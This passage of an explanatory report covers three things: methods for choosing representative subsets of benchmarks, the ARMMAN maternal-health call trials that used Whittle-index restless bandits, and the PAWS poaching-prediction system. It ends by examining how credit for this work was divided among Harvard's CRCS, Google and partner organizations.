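### How many metrics it takes

A greedy algorithm finds a subset of metrics that satisfies positional representation. It goes down the rankings and, each time a model has appeared in g more of them, marks those g appearances with a new color. It then repeatedly picks the metric that adds the most new colors until it has covered them all. A model with 23 first places has at least two colors at that rank. Each metric has at most one color per model, so the algorithm must choose at least two metrics that rank the model first.

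With n metrics, any valid subset needs at least n/g of them, rounded down, and sometimes more. Suppose there are four metrics, g is 2, and every pair of metrics agrees on the position of some model that the other two rank lower. A subset must include at least one metric from each pair, so it can leave out at most one metric, and the smallest valid subset has three metrics instead of two.

For m models, the greedy algorithm provably needs at most about (n/g) × (1 + ln m) metrics. With 100 metrics, 20 models and a group size of 10, it needs at least 10 and at most about 40. The paper also constructs cases in which every valid subset is nearly as large as this limit, so no algorithm could guarantee a much smaller subset in general.

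For proportionality, some subset of ln(2m)/ε² metrics is always enough, where m is the number of models and ε is the error, however many metrics the full set has. The proof shows that a random subset of that size works at least half the time. The bound is not much help for collections of realistic size. With 120 models and an error of 0.2, it is 137 metrics, and the BIG-bench data in the study had only 141. The researchers instead used an optimizer, which usually found the smallest valid subset directly.

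They tried their methods on three real collections, one of which had nothing to do with AI:

| Collection | Full set | Ranked items | Existing subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 tasks | 120 language model setups | 24 |
| HELM | 34 scenarios | 67 language models | 7 |
| Cal Hospital Compare | 50 safety measures | 282 California hospitals | 12 |

In all three, the greedy algorithm found a subset that was smaller than the existing one and satisfied positional representation at a smaller group size. The optimizer did even better when groups were small, and it also found smaller subsets with a lower proportionality error than the existing ones. Organizations that want to keep a carefully chosen subset can add to it instead. For the hospitals, adding fewer than five measures reduced the error considerably.

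These comparisons favor the new methods, because nobody had designed the existing subsets to satisfy the two definitions. Cal Hospital Compare chose its measures in an 18-month process with many stakeholders, who presumably cared about more than matching the full set's rankings. Procaccia and colleagues also acknowledged that HELM's developers never directly said their lite version should represent the full one. The BIG-bench rankings cover only three families of models, and count the same model several times if it was given different numbers of worked examples.

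The proofs guarantee that a subset reflects the rankings in the full set, but not that the full set is good. If the full set has too many tests of one kind, the subset will too. The definitions can be extended to require enough tests in each language or at each level of difficulty, but someone still has to choose the categories.

The guarantees also cover only models already in the rankings, but lite benchmarks are usually meant for testing new ones. The case studies compared subset sizes and errors on existing models, so they don't show how well a subset would rank later ones. The authors expected their subsets to work reasonably well in the short term and recommended reselecting them periodically as models and tests change.

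## Field trials in public health and conservation

Under Tambe, the most prominent applied projects at CRCS used algorithms to decide where a few workers should spend their time. In its 2024 flyer, CRCS described a partnership with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone, and a system called PAWS that helps park rangers find poachers' snares.

ARMMAN's mMitra program sends recorded messages to women throughout pregnancy and for a year after the birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. About 40% gradually stop engaging, according to Google Research's *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (2022). A personal call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN can make only a few hundred of these calls a week.

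### Choosing whom to call

The researchers treated this as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several slot machines to play. The problem is restless if the machines change even when nobody is playing them, as mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls.

Each week, a mother is in one of two states, "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds and "not engaging" otherwise. The program can either call her or not. Four transition probabilities give her chance of engaging the next week from each state, with and without a call. The program earns one point for every week a mother engages.

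Finding the best plan for all the mothers at once is impractical, since 7,668 mothers can be in 2^7,668 combinations of states. A shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988 scores each mother separately. Her score, called the Whittle index, measures how much a call is worth. It is the weekly payment the planner would have to receive for leaving her alone to make that as good as calling her. Each week, the health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

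Suppose there are three mothers, none of them listening, and the program can make one call. A call has no effect on a mother who is already listening, and each week of listening counts for 0.9 times as much as one a week earlier. The index is then

0.9 × (rise in the chance of listening next week) × (value of listening next week)

and the value of listening next week is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (chance of continuing to listen − chance of starting without a call)).

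| Mother | Starts without a call | Starts with a call | Continues once listening | Value of listening next week | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 40% | 90% | 3.57 | 0.96 |
| Bina | 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Charu | 5% | 10% | 90% | 4.26 | 0.19 |

Asha gets the call. A rule that maximized next week's listening would choose Bina, but she may well start listening again without a call, and she tends not to continue for long. A rule that helped the mother least likely to listen would choose Charu, but a call rarely persuades her. If Asha starts listening, her index falls to zero, and Bina is next if she still isn't listening.

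Estimating the probabilities is the hard part in practice, because ARMMAN had little data on how any one mother responded to calls. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), Mate, Madaan and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by listening pattern and pooled the data within each. They then used registration details, such as age, education and income, to predict a new mother's cluster. With 40 clusters and two states, they needed only 80 index values, which they could calculate in advance.

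### The first trial

Mate and colleagues tested the system for seven weeks from April 2021. They randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups of almost equal size. In one group, health workers called the mothers the algorithm chose, about 225 a week. In the second, they made the same number of calls in order of enrollment. In the third, they made no calls of this kind. Mothers in all three groups received the recorded messages and could request a call.

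The main measure was the "engagement drop", the fall since the start in the number of mothers engaging, added up over the seven weeks. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The algorithm's group had 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044), while the group called in order of enrollment had only 101 fewer (p = 0.74). The difference between the two calling methods was significant at the study's looser 10% threshold but not at 5% (p = 0.098).

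The effect was smaller than the percentage suggests. The 622 prevented drops amount to 622 more weeks of listening among 7,668 mothers over seven weeks, or about 1.2 percentage points. That is roughly 0.4 extra weeks per call during the trial, although some of the benefit may have come after it ended.

ARMMAN began using a version of the system, called SAHELI, in April 2022. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project, reports that SAHELI had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025. This is the number of mothers the system reached, not the number who listened more because of it.

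A second trial, with 9,000 mothers, tested a different way of training the model. The original method trained it to predict probabilities as accurately as possible, then used them to rank mothers. "Decision-focused learning" instead trains the model to choose the calls that lead to the most listening, even if some probabilities become less accurate. For six weeks, health workers called 300 mothers a week in each of two groups, one for each method. Verma and colleagues reported that the new method reduced drops in listening by 31% relative to a group that received no calls, compared with 10% for the original method.

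### Trials in which an algorithm assigns the calls

These trials are difficult to analyze. Standard statistical tests assume that participants' results are independent, but whether the algorithm chooses a mother depends on who else is in her group. In addition, most mothers in the first trial received no call, so ordinary variation in their results added noise but no information about the effect of the calls.

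*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) reduces the noise by using hypothetical swaps between groups. If two mothers in different groups were not called, and would not have been called had they traded places, swapping them leaves every call in the trial unchanged. Their results could therefore equally be counted in each other's groups. Averaging over all such swaps removes some of the effect of chance in assigning mothers to groups. This method raised the estimate for the first trial from 622 drops prevented to 815. The true number is unknown, but the researchers proved that the method is unbiased and never less precise than the usual comparison.

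In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) also ran the algorithm on the control group, without calling the mothers it selected, and compared those mothers with the ones it selected in the treated group.

This makes the effect of the calls easier to detect. Suppose each group has 1,000 mothers, the algorithm chooses 100, and each call adds one week of listening. If the number of weeks varies between mothers with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two groups' totals has a standard error of about 89 weeks. The calls add only 100 weeks in total, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing only the chosen mothers reduces the standard error to about 28 weeks.

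When Boehmer and colleagues reanalyzed the 9,000-mother trial, the overall results looked weaker than the 31% figure suggests. Over ten weeks, they could not establish a positive average effect for the older method, and for decision-focused learning the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was around zero. But the mothers decision-focused learning chose in the early weeks clearly benefited. This makes sense because the trial called 60% of the mothers in each treated group, and the later calls went to mothers the algorithm expected the calls to help less. The benefits also seemed to last well beyond the ten weeks.

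### From listening to health

More listening is useful only if it changes what mothers do. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested whether it does. The trial began with 34,453 registered mothers, half of whom were eligible for calls from health workers. The health workers made the calls between February and April 2024, calling each mother at most once. Interviewers who did not know which mothers had received a call later surveyed 701 who had answered one and 850 from the control group whom the algorithm would have chosen.

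The main results cover the first two of three monthly intakes:

| Answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.0 |

Dasgupta and colleagues called the first three differences statistically significant, although the one for iron misses the usual 5% threshold. They listed results for 22 questions, so about one would probably pass that threshold by chance even if the calls did nothing. The simplest correction for so many tests requires a p-value below about 0.0023, and none of the results meets it. The third intake showed no significant difference, which they attributed to its mothers already listening more.

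The birth weight result is hard to interpret. The researchers treated it as a sign of knowledge, but they scored only weights of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight would have been marked wrong. Nearly everyone in both groups said they knew the weight, so the difference may reflect the babies' actual weights or chance.

Mothers also entered the two groups differently. About 77% of the mothers chosen for a call answered it, and the survey left out the rest, while the control group had no such filter. Mothers who pick up the phone may be more engaged to begin with, although both groups had to answer the survey call, which probably removes some of this bias. A preliminary study in 2024 included mothers who missed the call and found positive trends but no conclusive effect.

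Verma and colleagues wrote in their review that increased engagement "translates directly" into better health behavior. Even if the calcium result is real, the trial can't establish that, because talking to a health worker may itself have reminded mothers to take their pills. The survey also relied on mothers' own reports and didn't measure health outcomes such as anemia. Google Research cited a correlation between regular listening and health, including a 17% increase in infants who tripled their birth weight within a year, but regular listeners may differ from other mothers in many ways. There is fairly good evidence that well-chosen calls increase listening, weak evidence that they change behavior, and no direct evidence that they improve health.

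A trial in early 2025 tested the timing of recorded messages in Kilkari, a much larger program that the Indian government runs with ARMMAN. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that learned which of seven time slots suited each mother, partly from the habits of similar mothers. Over two weeks, mothers in the treated group answered 46.3% of call attempts, compared with 44.8% in the control group. The treated group had been half a percentage point ahead before the change, so the gain was probably about one point. The trial did not measure health or behavior.

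### Mothers who never get a call

Ranking by expected benefit can repeatedly pass over the same people. In the example above, Charu is the least likely to listen, but she ranks last because a call would probably fail. In the first week of the 2021 trial, the algorithm chose mothers from only four clusters, while calling in order of enrollment reached 20. Since income and education help determine a mother's cluster, the system could unintentionally neglect poorer or less educated mothers. Mate and colleagues left fairness to future work and did not break down the calls by mothers' income or education.

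The argument for the ranking is that calls are scarce, and spreading them evenly had almost no measurable effect in that trial. Every mother also continued to receive the recorded messages. ARMMAN later limited each mother to one call, which spread the calls more widely.

But the index values a week of listening equally for everyone. A mother with a dangerous pregnancy has no priority over one with a healthy pregnancy if both would respond equally to a call. Some mothers were never ranked. In the 2024 trial on health behavior, only mothers who had answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks were eligible, and 19,970 of the 34,453 registered mothers remained after the researchers removed inactive ones. This rule avoids wasting calls on numbers that no longer work, but it also excludes women who have lost access to a phone. A program could give some mothers extra weight or reserve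 some calls for neglected groups, though this would probably reduce total listening.

### Predicting where poachers set snares

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, addresses a similar shortage of workers. Rangers can patrol only a small part of a large park, so PAWS uses records of past patrols to predict the risk of poaching in each area, then plans routes that start and end at a patrol post.

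The records are biased because rangers find snares only where they go, and they miss some even there. A park's apparent hotspots may simply be the places rangers visit most. PAWS partly corrects for this by accounting for how heavily rangers patrolled each area. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes one version that trained its models on data grouped by patrol intensity.

For example, suppose one area in five contains a snare, which a short patrol would find 20% of the time and a long patrol 80%. If rangers find nothing, the chance of a snare is still about 17% after a short patrol, but only 5% after a long one.

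In an early test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas that PAWS rated as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of past months, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). The result is encouraging, but two areas and one month are a small sample.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reported a larger haul in Cambodia, where rangers confiscated more than 1,000 snares in a month. That number alone doesn't show how many they would have found without PAWS. The 2019 version of PAWS also estimated how uncertain each prediction was and used those estimates to plan cautious patrols. Too much caution could make the bias worse by keeping rangers in familiar places. A later algorithm, described on Harvard CRCS's *Conservation* page, balances visits to known hotspots with exploration of rarely visited areas. It performed well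 in experiments on real poaching data.

PAWS has since become part of SMART, software that parks use to record patrols. More than 800 protected areas had adopted SMART by 2020, but it is unclear how many use PAWS's predictions.

### Who did the work

CRCS took credit for both projects fairly freely. It called PAWS "CRCS' PAWS project" in a news item, *Mongabay published feature on PAWS AI research for Wildlife Conservation* (2020), and the 2024 flyer credited "CRCS researchers" with the work on maternal health. The author affiliations in the papers on the ARMMAN trials differ from this account. The table counts authors by affiliation, with those who have two affiliations counted twice.

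| Paper | Authors | Harvard | Google | ARMMAN | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate and colleagues, first trial (2022) | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Mate and colleagues, swapping method (2023) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Boehmer and colleagues, chosen mothers only (2024) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, health behavior (2025) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Verma and colleagues, review (2026) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

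Tambe is an author of all five, and no author gave CRCS as an affiliation. He led Google's research program on AI for social good while directing the center, so his authorship alone doesn't show that a project was Harvard's. The 2021 preprint of the first trial listed him only under Google, and the published version added Harvard. Aditya Mate, one of its two lead authors, was a Harvard researcher who did the work as a Google intern. The acknowledgments list ARMMAN's staff and several individuals but not CRCS.

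Google's researchers thus did much of the algorithm work for the trials, while Harvard contributed more to the statistical methods. ARMMAN enrolled the mothers, collected the data and made the calls. In the Kilkari trial, its team also ran the experiment and had sole access to the raw data, while Google DeepMind advised on the algorithm and helped analyze the results. On its *Research monitoring evaluation model* page, ARMMAN credits researchers from "Harvard University and Google Research" for a related planning method.

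PAWS came from Tambe's research group, Teamcore, and predates his connection to CRCS. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) traced it to the early 2010s, when he was in California, and *Stay Ahead of Poachers* appeared about five months before he became director. CRCS's conservation page sends readers to Teamcore for more information. The World Wildlife Fund and the Wildlife Conservation Society were partners in the project.

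CRCS contributed people and meetings. Andrew Perrault worked on poaching patrols and tuberculosis treatment at the center, and in 2020 he published a paper with Mate, Tambe and two others on restless bandits in public health. The first ARMMAN trial built on that paper. Niclas Boehmer, who was first author on the 2024 paper on evaluation, co-organized a CRCS workshop on maternal and child health that April.

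The center's claim seems stronger for some smaller, local projects. Harvard CRCS's *Public health* page describes a map of unemployment by race and neighborhood that its researchers built with a Boston community organization. They also developed a method for forecasting demand at The Family Van, a mobile health clinic, but its use in daily operations was still under discussion.

The link to the rest of EconCS is weak. None of its other four professors (Chen, Gonczarowski, Parkes and Procaccia) co-wrote any of the five papers in the table or the paper on the Kilkari trial.
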